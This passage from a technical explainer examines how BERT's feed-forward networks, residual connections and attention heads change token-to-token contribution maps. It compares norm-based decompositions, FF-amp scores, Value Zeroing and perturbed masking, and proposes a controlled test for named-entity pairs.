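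The explanation of how the residual connection dilutes the network's effect relies on the complete formula, $r_{i \leftarrow j} = f_{i \leftarrow j} + z_{i \leftarrow j}$ for every source. In the earlier example, the incomplete formula in the paper's appendix would leave the contributions of "capital" and "Tokyo" at 0.5 and 1.5 after the residual connection, so "Tokyo" would still be ahead and the earlier order would not be restored.

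The appendix contains good evidence that the incomplete formula is a slip. Its derivation correctly adds the whole output of the attention block to the output of the network, but the next line replaces the attention block's output with only the target's own part. The condition for the other sources reads "$j \neq j$", which is never true. The formula for the first residual connection contains the same typo, so Kobayashi and colleagues may have copied the second formula from it. The decompositions in *GlobEnc* and DecompX both use the complete form.

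The program for the 2023 paper would show which version produced the results, but it was not available as of November 2025. Kobayashi and colleagues link to the programs for their 2020 and 2021 papers on their code page, *Implementations for 3 papers introducing to analyze Transformers using vector norms*, where they wrote that the 2023 program would "be public soon".

In the published numbers, the feed-forward network changes the map by 0.09 on average, even without the seven extreme dimensions, yet the map for the whole layer matches the map for the heads and first residual to within 0.01. Such a close match is much easier to explain with the complete formula than with the incomplete one, in which other tokens' contributions to the layer's output would come only from the feed-forward network, rescaled by the second normalization.

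The incomplete formula would change only the $n$ cells in which a token contributes to itself, which limits how far it could move the ranking. Even if all these cells moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, the contextualization change would be about $6/n$, or 0.05 for a passage of 128 tokens. The reported change at the second residual connection reaches 0.09 in one layer, which is above this limit unless the passages are much shorter.

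However, the same limit should apply to the first residual connection, which does change only these cells, yet the paper reports an average change of 0.59 there. Something else must differ between the maps before and after it. Perhaps the program averaged the heads' lengths for the first map and summed their vectors for the second, or rescaled each row before ranking the cells. If it rescaled the rows, the limit would not hold at the second residual connection either, so this clue is weaker than the first.

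If the results come from the incomplete formula, the most doubtful finding is that the second residual connection moves the map back in every layer. The final map for the whole layer would also need recalculating. Other parts of the argument don't depend on the formula. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths of the network's complete input and output, which are the same however we divide them among sources. The test with the seven dimensions uses only the maps before and after the feed-forward network.

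The complete formula also predicts the dilution. If the residual connection adds back a vector more than twice as long as the network's output, the earlier contributions will usually dominate the sum. Running both versions on BERT-base would take little extra work, because they use the same $f_{i \leftarrow j}$ and $z_{i \leftarrow j}$.

### How much each component adds, whatever the source

A component can add a large vector to a representation and leave the order of its sources unchanged. To see how much a component adds in total, we need a decomposition by component rather than by source. In 2022, Mickus, Paperno and Constant, in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, showed how to write any representation in BERT as a sum of four terms:

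$$e = e_{\text{input}} + e_{\text{attention}} + e_{\text{FF}} + e_{\text{bias}} .$$

The first term comes from the token's input vector. The second sums the contributions of all the attention heads in the layers so far, and the third sums those of the feed-forward networks. The last collects the biases and the means that the layer normalizations subtract. Each contribution is divided by the standard deviation and multiplied by the $\gamma$ vector of every normalization it has passed through.

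The share of a term $t$ is its dot product with the whole representation, divided by the squared length of the representation:

$$\mu(e, t) = \frac{e \cdot t}{\lVert e \rVert^2} .$$

The four shares add up to one. This score depends on direction as well as length, so a long vector can have a small share. For example, the terms $(4, 0)$ and $(-1, 2)$ add up to $(3, 2)$ and have shares of 12/13 and 1/13, although the first is less than twice as long as the second. A term that points away from the total has a negative share.

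Mickus and colleagues computed the shares in BERT-base for 10,000 sentences (almost 900,000 tokens) from European Parliament proceedings. The input term dominates at first but falls to 0.045 by the last layer. The attention term averages no more than 0.3 in any layer. The feed-forward term has a share of 0.4 or more in most layers. The bias term is the largest of the four at layer 11 and still accounts for up to 23% of the final representation.

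The input's small share is consistent with the low context-mixing ratios from 2021. In those ratios, whatever earlier layers have added at a token's position counts as the token's own. Mickus and colleagues count only what remains of the vector that entered the first layer, and that vector's share shrinks as the layers add more.

The large feed-forward share is also consistent with the small net change in the maps. If a feed-forward network tripled the contribution of every source, its share would be large and the contextualization change would be zero. The network can also produce a large output from its biases, which the norm-based maps leave out. The term $e_{\text{FF}}$ excludes only the output bias, so it still includes the effect of the first bias vector, $b_1$, on the hidden units. We can't determine from either measure how much of the feed-forward share comes from other tokens.

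Mickus and colleagues point out that the feed-forward network may have an advantage because it comes after the attention heads, so its output passes through one fewer normalization. They also warn that the terms are not independent. What a feed-forward network adds depends on what the attention heads supplied, so a share of 0.4 does not mean that the representation would lose 40% of its content without the feed-forward networks.

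They could not split the feed-forward term by source because of the activation function. To check whether they could ignore it, they fitted a linear map to each network's inputs and outputs. The map left 30% to 60% of the variation unexplained, depending on the layer, so the nonlinearity matters. They noted that their approach needed only an efficient way to carry a sum of vectors through the activation. The proportional rule behind the 2023 maps provides this, so it should now be possible to combine the two decompositions and measure how much of the feed-forward share at [MASK] comes from "Tokyo".

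Mickus and colleagues also tested which terms are useful for different tasks, and found that the most useful term was not always the one with the largest share. They trained a simple classifier to identify the original token at positions chosen for prediction, as in BERT's training. It was right almost 54% of the time using only the feed-forward term, and less often using only the attention term. The attention term was better for telling apart the senses of a word, and leaving out the feed-forward term gave better results than using the full representation. Combinations without the feed-forward term also gave the best average results for recognizing names with BERT without fine-tuning, although the results varied a lot between training runs.

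A feed-forward network might strengthen the contribution of one part of a name to another even if its own output doesn't help much in recognizing names. The classifiers measure what can be read from the total output of all the networks, while the maps measure how a single network changes the contribution of each source.

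## Comparing word pairs, including pairs of named entities

The contextualization change is a single number for a whole attention map, so we can't use it to see which words a component links more closely. A feed-forward network could raise the contribution of "Marshall" to "Islands" wherever the two occur together and hardly affect BERT-base's average of 0.21. To detect this, we need a score for each cell of the map and a fair way to compare different kinds of word pairs.

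### The FF-amp score

To find out which pairs the feed-forward network favours, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Map*, compared the maps from just before and just after the network cell by cell. They rescaled each map so that every column summed to 1, then subtracted the earlier map from the later one. They call the result for a cell its FF-amp score. With rows for targets and columns for sources,

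$$\mathrm{FFamp}_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert f_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \lVert f_{m \leftarrow j} \rVert} - \frac{\lVert z_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \lVert z_{m \leftarrow j} \rVert} ,$$

where $m$ runs over all the targets in the text.

Some rescaling is necessary because the network's output is less than half as long as its input in most layers of BERT-base. If we subtracted the raw lengths, most pairs in those layers would have negative scores, and we would learn only that the vectors had become shorter.

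Here are invented lengths for a text of three tokens, before and after the network:

| | Source "Marshall" | Source "Islands" | Source "voted" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target "Marshall" | 6 → 4 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| Target "Islands" | 2 → 3 | 6 → 15 | 2 → 2 |
| Target "voted" | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 | 7 → 7 |
| Column sum | 10 → 10 | 10 → 20 | 10 → 10 |

Dividing by the column sums and subtracting gives the FF-amp scores:

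| | Source "Marshall" | Source "Islands" | Source "voted" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target "Marshall" | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Target "Islands" | +0.10 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Target "voted" | +0.10 | −0.05 | 0 |

The contribution of "Marshall" to "Islands" rises from 2/10 to 3/10 of its column's total, so its score is +0.10. The contribution of "Islands" to "voted" also rises from 2 to 3, but its score is −0.05 because "Islands" contributes much more to itself than before, which reduces the share going to "voted". The scores in each column add up to zero, so any gain for one target is offset by losses for other targets in the same column.

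### Which axis the normalization runs over

When columns sum to 1, the score measures how a source's contributions are spread over the targets. But asking whether the network makes "Tokyo" matter more to [MASK] usually means comparing "Tokyo" with the other sources at [MASK], which requires rows that sum to 1.

The two versions can give scores with opposite signs. At the target "Islands", "Marshall" contributes 2 out of a total of 10 before the network and 3 out of 20 after it. Normalizing by row gives a score of $0.15 - 0.20 = -0.05$, whereas normalizing by column gave +0.10.

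Normalizing by column also doesn't remove differences between targets. Suppose the network changed the original map only by doubling every contribution to "Islands". The mix of sources at "Islands" would stay the same, but the three scores in that row would be about +0.13, +0.15 and +0.13. If the network produces a long output vector for a target, all of that target's sources can therefore look amplified.

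Kobayashi and colleagues state in a footnote that each column sums to 1, and they define cell $(i, j)$ as the contribution of input $j$ to output $i$. If the first index is the row, as is usual, they normalized over targets. If their program or figures put the targets in the columns, they normalized over sources instead. Confirming which they did would require their program, which is unreleased.

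For the sentence "Tokyo is the capital of [MASK].", the finding that the network in layer 12 amplifies "Tokyo" could mean either that a larger share of what "Tokyo" contributes to the nine targets now goes to [MASK], or that "Tokyo" now supplies a larger share of what [MASK] receives. Only the second would mean that the contribution of "Tokyo" grew relative to that of "capital".

Shares also depend on the length of the text. The average share in a column is 1/9 in the example sentence and 1/128 in a passage of 128 tokens, so scores can be much larger in a short text. Anyone averaging FF-amp scores over texts of different lengths should account for this, whichever axis they normalize over.

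### The pairs with the highest scores

Kobayashi and colleagues computed the scores for BERT-base and GPT-2 on the 992 Wikipedia passages from their earlier work. They averaged each subword pair's scores over all its occurrences, so every contribution from "soap" to "opera" counts towards one entry. They left out each token's contribution to itself and any pair that occurred only once.

These are some of the ten most amplified pairs in each of several layers. The target comes first, and the arrow points to it from the source:

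| BERT-base layer | Amplified pairs | GPT-2 layer | Amplified pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | opera ← soap, ##night ← week | 1 | ies ← stud, ning ← begin |
| 3 | toys ← ##hop, ' ← t | 3 | than ← rather, others ← among |
| 6 | with ← charged, fleming ← colin | 6 | del ← del, route ← route |
| 9 | but ← difficulty, she ← teacher | 8 | 08 ← 2007, 14 ← density |
| 11 | tiny ← tiny, highway ← highway | 12 | operational ← not, daring ← has |

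In GPT-2, a token receives contributions only from earlier tokens, which confirms that the ending of "studies" is the target and "stud" is the source.

In the early layers, many of the pairs are pieces of the same word, such as "toys" and "##hop" in "toyshop", or parts of a compound noun, such as "soap opera". In layer 6 of BERT-base, the pairs come from a common expression, "charged with", and a person's name, Colin Fleming. In layer 11, the examples are two occurrences of the same word. The pairs in layer 9 are harder to explain. The word "she" might well refer to a teacher, but "difficulty" has no obvious connection to "but".

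One of the paper's authors sorted the 50 highest-scoring pairs in each layer by hand into seven categories, including pieces of one word, compound nouns, common expressions, repeated tokens, named entities and "other". For comparison, the same author sorted 50 random pairs and 50 random pairs of adjacent tokens. The mix of categories in each layer differed from both random samples. Pieces of one word were especially common in the early layers. Kobayashi and colleagues link this to 2019 work by Tenney and others that describes BERT as a pipeline, with simpler processing in the early layers and more advanced processing later.

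They conclude that the network amplifies combinations that belong together in the language, from pieces of words up to names. The early layers support this most clearly, since pieces of the same word are unlikely to fill so much of the ranking by accident. The results for the late layers are less certain. In layers 10 and 11, most of the network's effect on the map came from seven extreme dimensions, which the next layer normalization shrinks. The FF-amp score compares the maps before that normalization, so a pair such as "highway" and "highway" may no longer stand out in the layer's output.

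### Words that often occur together

The network might simply amplify any two words that often appear in the same text. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\, P(b)} .$$

They calculated it from a full copy of Wikipedia in three ways, counting two subwords as co-occurring if they appeared in the same article, the same sentence, or the same stretch of 512 tokens. They left out special tokens and pairs of identical subwords. The rank correlation with BERT-base's FF-amp scores was only 0.06 to 0.14 in every layer, so they concluded that simple co-occurrence does not explain the amplification.

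This rules out a general tendency to amplify words in proportion to how often they share a text. It is weaker evidence about the top 50 pairs, because they have almost no influence on a correlation over thousands of pairs. The words in "soap opera", "rather than" and "Colin Fleming" seem likely to occur together far more often than chance would predict. Comparing the PMI of the top 50 pairs with that of other pairs would be a more direct test.

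The counts also leave out direction and adjacency, which both matter for fixed expressions. PMI is the same in both directions, whereas "opera" with "soap" as its source has a different FF-amp score from "soap" with "opera" as its source. The smallest window is a whole sentence, so the counts don't separate words that merely share a topic from words that stand next to each other. Counting how often one word directly follows the other would come closer to what a language model could learn about "soap opera".

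### What the top of a ranking can show

Kobayashi and colleagues chose the categories after looking at pairs with high scores, so some overrepresentation in the top 50 was almost guaranteed. A second set of passages would have provided a fair test. A single annotator, who was also an author, decided what counted as a common expression or a named entity, so we don't know how often another person would have agreed.

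The samples of 50 random pairs show only roughly how common each category is. If 5 of the 50 were named entities, for example, the true share could be from about 4% to 21%.

Rare pairs also have noisier averages, which are more likely to be extreme. Suppose 10,000 name pairs occur twice each, 10,000 other pairs occur eight times each, and the network treats both kinds identically. If individual scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the averages have a standard deviation of 0.71 for the name pairs and 0.35 for the others. The 50 highest and 50 lowest averages would almost certainly all belong to name pairs.

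Excluding pairs that occur only once removes the noisiest averages, but pairs that occur twice can still be included. For names, both occurrences may well come from one article about the same person, in which case they amount to little more than one observation.

The random adjacent pairs partly control for distance, but not for word frequency or the number of pieces BERT splits a word into, and names differ from most other words in both. The hand-sorted categories are therefore useful for forming hypotheses about what the network does, but they cannot be used to determine whether it processes names differently from other words.

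### The named-entity claim in the first version

The first version of the paper, *Feed-Forward Blocks Control Contextualization in Masked Language Models*, made a broader claim about named entities. Its abstract states that each of the components that earlier analyses had overlooked changes contextualization for special word pairs, such as pairs of named entities. Kobayashi and colleagues posted this version in February 2023 and revised the paper in October 2023 and April 2024.

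The hand-sorted pairs cannot support a claim that broad. They come from the maps just before and just after the feed-forward network, so they do not show which pairs the second residual connection or the second layer normalization emphasises.

In the later abstract, Kobayashi and colleagues make the narrower claim that feed-forward networks "emphasize specific types of linguistic compositions", and they no longer mention named entities. This wording fits the pair study better because it attributes the effect to the feed-forward network alone and refers to parts that combine into a whole.

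### Pieces of one name and two different entities

"Marshall" and "Islands" together name one thing that neither word identifies alone. For a model, combining them is much like combining "toys" and "##hop". The tokens are usually adjacent, and the model can learn the combination just by seeing it often.

"Tokyo" and "Japan" name different things that are connected by a fact about the world, and the two words may be far apart in a sentence. If a component raises the contribution of "Tokyo" to "Japan", it might be using that fact, or it might respond to any two names, or any two nouns, in the same sentence.

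In the pair study, the two words in a pair such as "Colin Fleming" are parts of one name. The example sentence comes closer to pairing two different entities, but the second is masked. The network amplifies "Tokyo" at [MASK], where BERT has to predict "Japan", but this is a single sentence that the group chose as an illustration. We can't tell whether the amplification happens because "Tokyo" is a name, because it is the most informative word in the sentence, or because the target is [MASK].

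Recent work on how models recall facts comes closer to measuring a connection between two entities. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of contribution vector as norm-based analysis. The source is the last token of the first entity, and the target is the position just before the model produces the second entity. The vectors can be kept separate for each head or summed over heads. The models studied generate text rather than fill gaps, and the decomposition by source covers only the attention heads. Still, using the last token is a practical way to handle names that consist of several tokens, a problem that arises in any study of two entities.

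The closest recent relative of BERT in this literature is a masked diffusion language model, which writes text by filling in [MASK] tokens. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (October 2026) traces a fact from the subject's name to [MASK] by restoring the model's internal states at either position and checking which restoration recovers the prediction. On 194 examples, restoring a whole layer's state at the subject scored 0.7 to 0.9 through most of the network, while restoring it at [MASK] scored close to zero. The two scores crossed around layers 25 to 28, and the score at [MASK] approached 1 in the last few layers.

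The same experiment measured attention and the feed-forward networks separately. Restoring only the attention output had its largest effect at the subject in the first layer, with a score of about 0.23. At [MASK], the effect of attention peaked at only about 0.12, near the top of the model, and the effect of the feed-forward network peaked around layer 27. Both components therefore play a part at [MASK] late in this network. A single amplified contribution in one sentence at layer 12 of BERT-base, its last layer, is too little to support a comparison with this result. The restoration experiment has no control pairs, so it shows where the model handles a fact but not whether it treats entities differently from other words.

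*Attention on Multiword Expressions* (2025) studies attention to fixed expressions in BERT-based models in several languages, so it is more relevant to a single name like "Marshall Islands" than to a pair like "Tokyo" and "Japan". None of these works compares pairs of different entities with matched pairs of other words in BERT, one component at a time.

### A proposal for a test with matched controls

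The test below is a proposal, not a published method. It would use the decompositions from the previous sections to check whether a component processes a pair of named entities differently from a similar pair of other words.

The score should compare sources at the same target and ignore the target's own contribution, which the context-mixing ratio already covers. For the feed-forward network, a suitable score is

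$$A_{i,j} = \log \frac{\lVert f_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert}{\lVert z_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert} - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq i} \log \frac{\lVert f_{i \leftarrow k} \rVert}{\lVert z_{i \leftarrow k} \rVert} .$$

The first term measures the factor by which the network lengthens or shortens the source's contribution, and the second subtracts the average of this measure over all the other tokens' contributions to that target. In the three-token example, the contribution of "Marshall" to "Islands" grows by half and that of "voted" stays the same, so "Marshall" scores $0.41 - 0.20$, or about 0.20. If the network doubled every contribution to "Islands", all its scores would be zero. A longer text does not automatically make the scores smaller.

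The disadvantage of a logarithm is that it scores the growth of a tiny contribution from 0.001 to 0.002 the same as the growth of a large one from 1 to 2. It would therefore be sensible to also report the change in the source's share, with rows that sum to 1.

For the other components, we replace $f$ with the contributions after that component and $z$ with the contributions before it. We don't need to test the first residual connection, because it changes only the target's own contribution, so every score would be zero. The attention heads have no earlier map to compare with, so we can instead use the length of each source's contribution as a share of the total from other tokens.

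CoNLL-2003, the news text with annotated names that Kobayashi and colleagues used in 2021, could supply both kinds of pair. Pairs of words from one name should be compared with both ordinary neighbouring words and compound nouns that are not names, such as "soap opera". If names differ from ordinary neighbours but not from compound nouns, the component favours fixed combinations in general. Only a difference from the compound nouns would suggest an effect specific to names.

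The control for a pair of different entities would be two common nouns in the same order and at the same distance. "Tokyo" and "Japan" are six tokens apart in "Tokyo is the largest city in Japan", so the two nouns should also be six tokens apart. We could also replace "Japan" with an unrelated country of similar frequency to separate the effect of the fact from the effect of the names. But the sentence would then be false, and BERT's training to correct words that do not fit might affect the result.

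Control pairs need to match the distance between the words being compared, because models link nearby words more strongly whatever the words are. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) measured interactions between pairs of tokens in BERT-base and GPT-2 by replacing tokens with padding and comparing the joint effect of two tokens with their separate effects. On average, the interaction weakened steadily as the two tokens moved apart. It also weakened as the pair moved further from the word the model had to predict, so when the target is at [MASK], controls should also match the pair's distance from it.

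Part of this preference is built into the attention heads. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) split the first layer's attention in GPT-2 into effects of position, effects of the tokens, and mixtures of the two. The weights alone were enough to explain why the heads favour close tokens and how they help join pieces of words. Parts of a name therefore probably have an advantage before they reach the feed-forward network. Also matching the controls on the length of the contribution at that point would help show what the network adds.

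Rarer words tend to have longer transformed vectors, so the source words should have similar frequencies, and so should the target words. Because BERT splits many names into several tokens, each word and its control should also have the same number of tokens. The simplest approach would be to start with single-token names, then repeat the analysis with longer ones, using the last token or an average over all of them. The first analysis would over-represent famous names, since BERT's vocabulary contains few others.

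The BERT models in the 2023 study ignore capital letters, so they have to identify a name from the word itself and its context. RoBERTa keeps capitals and can use them as well. Testing both could show whether the effect depends on how easily a model can identify names.

The estimate for a component is the average difference in score between each pair and its control. A bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty by recalculating this average on many random resamples of the data and measuring how much it varies. It should resample whole sentences instead of individual pairs, because pairs in one sentence share the same context and often the same target. If each sentence has 10 pairs whose differences have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is 3.7 times what it would be for independent pairs, so a thousand such pairs provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. If a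 name recurs throughout an article, resampling whole articles is safer, and drawing the controls from the same article would keep each pair and its control together.

Testing the attention heads, the two layer normalizations, the feed-forward network and the second residual connection in each of the 12 layers, for two kinds of entity pair, would take 120 tests. About six of these would be significant at the 5% level even if entities made no difference. Using a second set of controls would add more tests.

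The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.04%. This is stricter than necessary when neighbouring layers produce similar results, and the bootstrap allows a less strict correction. For each resample, we calculate how far each of the 120 averages is from its original value, in units of its standard error, and keep only the largest distance. A component counts as treating entities differently if its original average is further from zero, in the same units, than 95% of these largest distances.

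Repeating the test on the retrained copies of BERT-base would show whether a difference is typical of that kind of model or specific to one training run. The score for the whole feed-forward block, with $y$ in place of $f$, is also important because the next layer never receives a difference that appears after the feed-forward network but disappears by the end of the block.

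## Checking the scores by intervention

A decomposition divides up an output the model has already computed, so it doesn't show what the vector at [MASK] would have been without "Tokyo". We need an intervention to find that out, and we can also use it to check whether a finding depends on the rule we chose for splitting the activation function.

### Value Zeroing step by step

Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, removes what one source passes through the attention heads of one layer. To measure the effect of "Tokyo" on [MASK] in layer 12 of BERT-base:

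1. Run the model on the sentence and store the layer's output at [MASK], $y_7$.
2. Set the value vectors of "Tokyo" to zero in all 12 heads of layer 12, but keep every query, key and attention weight.
3. Recompute the rest of the layer, which gives a new output $\tilde{y}_7^{\neg 2}$.
4. Measure how far the output has turned.

The distance is one minus the cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{VZ}_{i,j} = 1 - \frac{\tilde{y}_i^{\neg j} \cdot y_i}{\lVert \tilde{y}_i^{\neg j} \rVert \, \lVert y_i \rVert} .$$

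The raw score is 0 if the output keeps its direction and 1 if the new output is perpendicular to the old one. Repeating the steps for every source and dividing each raw score by their total gives each target a row of scores that sum to one.

If we deleted "Tokyo" from the layer's input instead, the keys would change too, and [MASK] would spread its attention differently over the remaining words. We would then be measuring the combined effect of losing "Tokyo" and giving the other words extra weight.

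The heads' output is a sum over sources, so setting the value vectors of source $j$ to zero subtracts exactly its contribution vector:

$$\tilde{a}_i^{\neg j} = a_i - c_{i,j} .$$

Up to this point, Value Zeroing and the norm-based analysis work with the same vector. The decomposition then keeps the standard deviations and the activation factors $\Phi(p_i)$ at their original values, while Value Zeroing recomputes them for the smaller sum. Both methods require about the same amount of computation. For a passage of 128 tokens, Value Zeroing sends 16,384 altered vectors and 128 original ones through the feed-forward network, and the decomposition also needs 16,512 passes.

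The two methods' scores for a token's effect on itself are not comparable. Setting the value vectors of [MASK] to zero removes only what [MASK] passes to itself through attention. The residual connection still adds all of $x_7$, which the norm-based maps include in the token's own contribution.

### How the norm-based scores compared

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* reports three kinds of evaluation. The first uses sentences where a known word determines the right form at [MASK], such as "pictures" requiring "do". The other two compare the scores with probing results and with the model's decisions. Value Zeroing did better than the earlier methods in all three. Among the norm-based scores, the lengths of the heads' contributions did better than maps of the whole attention block in the first evaluation.

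Some of the advantage on those sentences may come from how the methods calculate their scores rather than what they detect. Value Zeroing leaves the residual connection out of the target's own term, so that term doesn't outweigh the other words' terms as it does in the norm-based maps.

Cosine distance also exaggerates differences between sources. Suppose the output is $(10, 0)$, and it becomes $(10, 2)$ without source A and $(10, 1)$ without source B. Removing A moves the output twice as far as removing B, but the cosine distances are 0.019 and 0.005, a ratio of almost four to one. This happens because cosine distance grows with the square of the movement when changes are small. After normalization, A gets 80% of the total instead of 67%. If the decisive word usually moves [MASK] furthest, its share grows without any change in the ranking. The test's ranking-based measure avoids this problem,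 so its results are the better guide.

The paper first appeared in January 2023, shortly before Kobayashi and colleagues posted their decomposition of the feed-forward network. It therefore covers only the older scores, and we can't use its results to judge the FF-amp score or the maps for the whole feed-forward block.

### Replacing values instead of removing them

*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) applies Value Zeroing to Wikipedia biographies in which two to six words reveal the person's gender. One introduces Ron Masak as an actor who started out on the stage, and BERT has to fill in the pronoun in "much of [MASK] work". The cues are "Ron", "Masak", "actor" and "He".

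The earliest cues had the largest effect on [MASK] from the middle layers of BERT onwards. After fine-tuning on this task, the first cue dominated. In GPT-2, the last cues had the largest effect instead. The lengths of the heads' contributions gave results consistent with Value Zeroing, while attention weights showed no clear pattern.

The first two cues are the person's first and last names. When Amirzadeh and colleagues replaced both names with "he" or "she", the pattern stayed the same, so the position of the cues explains it better than their being names. Without this control, a study of named entities could easily have concluded that BERT favours names.

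They checked the result with a different intervention, value patching. They made a version of each text with the opposite gender, such as "Amy Willinsky is an American actress", ran the model on it, and stored the value vectors. Then they ran the model on the original text, replaced one token's value vector in one layer with the stored one, and recorded how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell. The cues that contributed most to the representation at [MASK] under Value Zeroing also had the largest effects on the prediction.

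Patching has the advantage of using vectors the model produces for real text, but the altered text changes every cue at once. From the second layer on, the stored vector for "actress" can already contain information from "Amy" and "She", so replacing it may change more than the contribution of one word.

The agreement between the methods is useful evidence, particularly for the 2020 lengths in BERT. The check is only partly independent, because Alishahi and Mohebbi also worked on the paper that introduced Value Zeroing. It also covers only texts the model got right and only one kind of dependency.

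### Narrowing the test to one head or to the feed-forward network

Value Zeroing treats the layer as a whole, but small changes are enough to make it test single components. The two variants below are proposals, not part of the published method.

To test one head, we set the source's value vector to zero in that head alone, which subtracts $c_{i,j}^h$ from the heads' output. The effects of the 12 heads may not add up to the effect of removing the source from all of them, because contributions from different heads can cancel. We should therefore also test all heads together, and any group of heads that seem to have the same function.

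To test the feed-forward network, we compare the altered and original vectors at two points in the layer instead of only at the end. Let $\tilde{z}_i^{\neg j}$ and $\tilde{f}_i^{\neg j}$ be the vectors before and after the network when source $j$ is missing. The change that the source makes at each point is

$$\Delta z_{i,j} = z_i - \tilde{z}_i^{\neg j} , \qquad \Delta f_{i,j} = f_i - \tilde{f}_i^{\neg j} .$$

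We can put these into the same form as the earlier proposal for comparing word pairs:

$$R_{i,j} = \log \frac{\lVert \Delta f_{i,j} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta z_{i,j} \rVert} - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq i} \log \frac{\lVert \Delta f_{i,k} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta z_{i,k} \rVert} .$$

A positive score means the network enlarges the effect of removing this source more than it does for the average source at the same target. Replacing $f$ with $r$ or $y$ extends the test to the second residual connection and the second layer normalization. We can then compare names with the same matched controls as before.

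The invented example with two hidden units shows why this check is worth making. Source A supplies $(0.5, -3)$ and source B supplies $(1.5, 2)$. If we remove each source in turn and apply GELU again, the two methods rank them in opposite orders:

| | Length of the source's share after GELU | Change in the output if we remove the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source A | 0.68 | 2.18 |
| Source B | 1.50 | 1.62 |

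The order changes because A suppresses what B supplies to the second unit, and integrated gradients barely reflect this suppression. So if a pair of names scores low on the decomposition but high on removal, suppression is a likely reason.

Names can also span several tokens, which complicates scoring. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) describes a version of Value Zeroing for speech, where a word covers many short frames of audio. This version zeroes the value vectors of all of one word's frames at once, then measures the change at each frame of the target word. The same approach would work for the tokens of "Colin Fleming". Amirzadeh and colleagues instead tested each piece of a split word separately and took the highest score, which can underestimate the word's effect if two pieces carry the same information and either one is enough.

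More recent work applies Value Zeroing to models other than BERT. *Listening or Reading?* (2025), for example, uses it to measure how much a speech translation model relies on the audio and how much on a written transcript. The paper doesn't test the method against others, so it adds no evidence about which score is most accurate.

### Perturbed masking

All these tests change vectors inside the model. *Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) changes the input text instead, so it requires access only to the final representations.

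For the effect of "Tokyo" on "Japan" in "Tokyo is the capital of Japan.", they would first mask the target, giving the familiar sentence "Tokyo is the capital of [MASK]." They would then mask the source as well, giving "[MASK] is the capital of [MASK]." The score is the distance between the final vectors at the last [MASK]:

$$I_{i,j} = \bigl\lVert H(x_{\setminus i})_i - H(x_{\setminus i,j})_i \bigr\rVert ,$$

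where $H(\cdot)_i$ is BERT's final representation at position $i$, and the subscripts after the backslash list the masked positions. Masking the target first matters because the vector at an unmasked "Japan" would mostly reflect that word itself. Wu and colleagues also tried a second score, the drop in the probability of the correct word.

To see whether the scores reflect grammar, they built a dependency tree for each sentence. Such a tree links every word to its head, the word it depends on grammatically. They chose the tree without crossing links that had the highest total score, then compared it with annotations by linguists. They used BERT-base, and all methods received the correct main word of the sentence in advance. These are the percentages of words with the correct head:

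| Method | Short newspaper sentences (WSJ10) | 1,000 mixed sentences (PUD) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, distance between vectors | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| BERT, drop in probability | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| Always choose the next word | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Always choose the previous word | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| Untrained BERT, distance between vectors | 16.9 | 10.2 |

The gap between trained and untrained BERT shows that the scores reflect something the model learned. The lead over the next-word rule is much smaller, and Wu and colleagues concluded that most of the relations they recovered are simple and local. When they ignored the direction of the links, the lead on the mixed sentences grew from 6.7 to 12.2 percentage points. Some of the remaining errors reflect different conventions for choosing the head of a phrase. In "on Sunday", their method chose "on", while the annotation has "Sunday".

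They also split sentences into phrases, choosing splits with large effects within each part and small effects between parts. BERT's phrases matched the annotation with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 42.1 on a standard newspaper test set. A rule that always splits off the first word scored 39.8, and a neural network designed to find phrases scored 49.4. For subordinate clauses, the simple rule recovered 68.8%, BERT 51.9%, and the neural network 15.4%.

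A version that masks whole spans of text at once chose the correct link for about 34% of the clauses in a document, compared with 41.5% for always choosing the previous clause. Still, masking a span is a natural way to treat a name with several words.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge the modest scores but argue that BERT's own structure need not match one designed by linguists. To support this, they tested BERT's trees in a sentiment classifier. Its accuracy was 75.99% on laptop reviews and 81.21% on restaurant reviews, compared with 76.08% and 80.98% using trees from a trained parser. These differences are small, and even simple chains of neighbouring words reached 74.39% and 80.82%, so this is weak evidence that BERT's trees are especially useful.

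For our purposes, the main limitation of perturbed masking is that it measures the effect on the whole model. Removing "Tokyo" from the input can change what every layer computes, including the representations of all the other words. A large score therefore shows that "Tokyo" matters to the prediction of "Japan", but not whether the feed-forward network in layer 12 contributed.

### What a token's representation reveals about its neighbours

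If a component mixes "Islands" into the representation of "Marshall", we might expect traces of "Islands" there afterwards. *Reconstruction Probing* (Kim, Khilnani and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a model can recover a sentence from the representation of just one of its tokens.

They first ran the model on the complete sentence and stored the representation of one token, say "Buddy" in "Buddy chased Cookie", at every layer. Then they masked all the other tokens, ran the model again, and inserted the stored vectors at the position of "Buddy" in each layer. The model had to predict "chased" and "Cookie" from those vectors. As a baseline, they masked the whole sentence and left out the position vectors, so the model could rely only on how common each word is.

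The score compares the odds of the correct word in the two runs. If $p$ is its probability with "Buddy" and $q$ its probability in the baseline,

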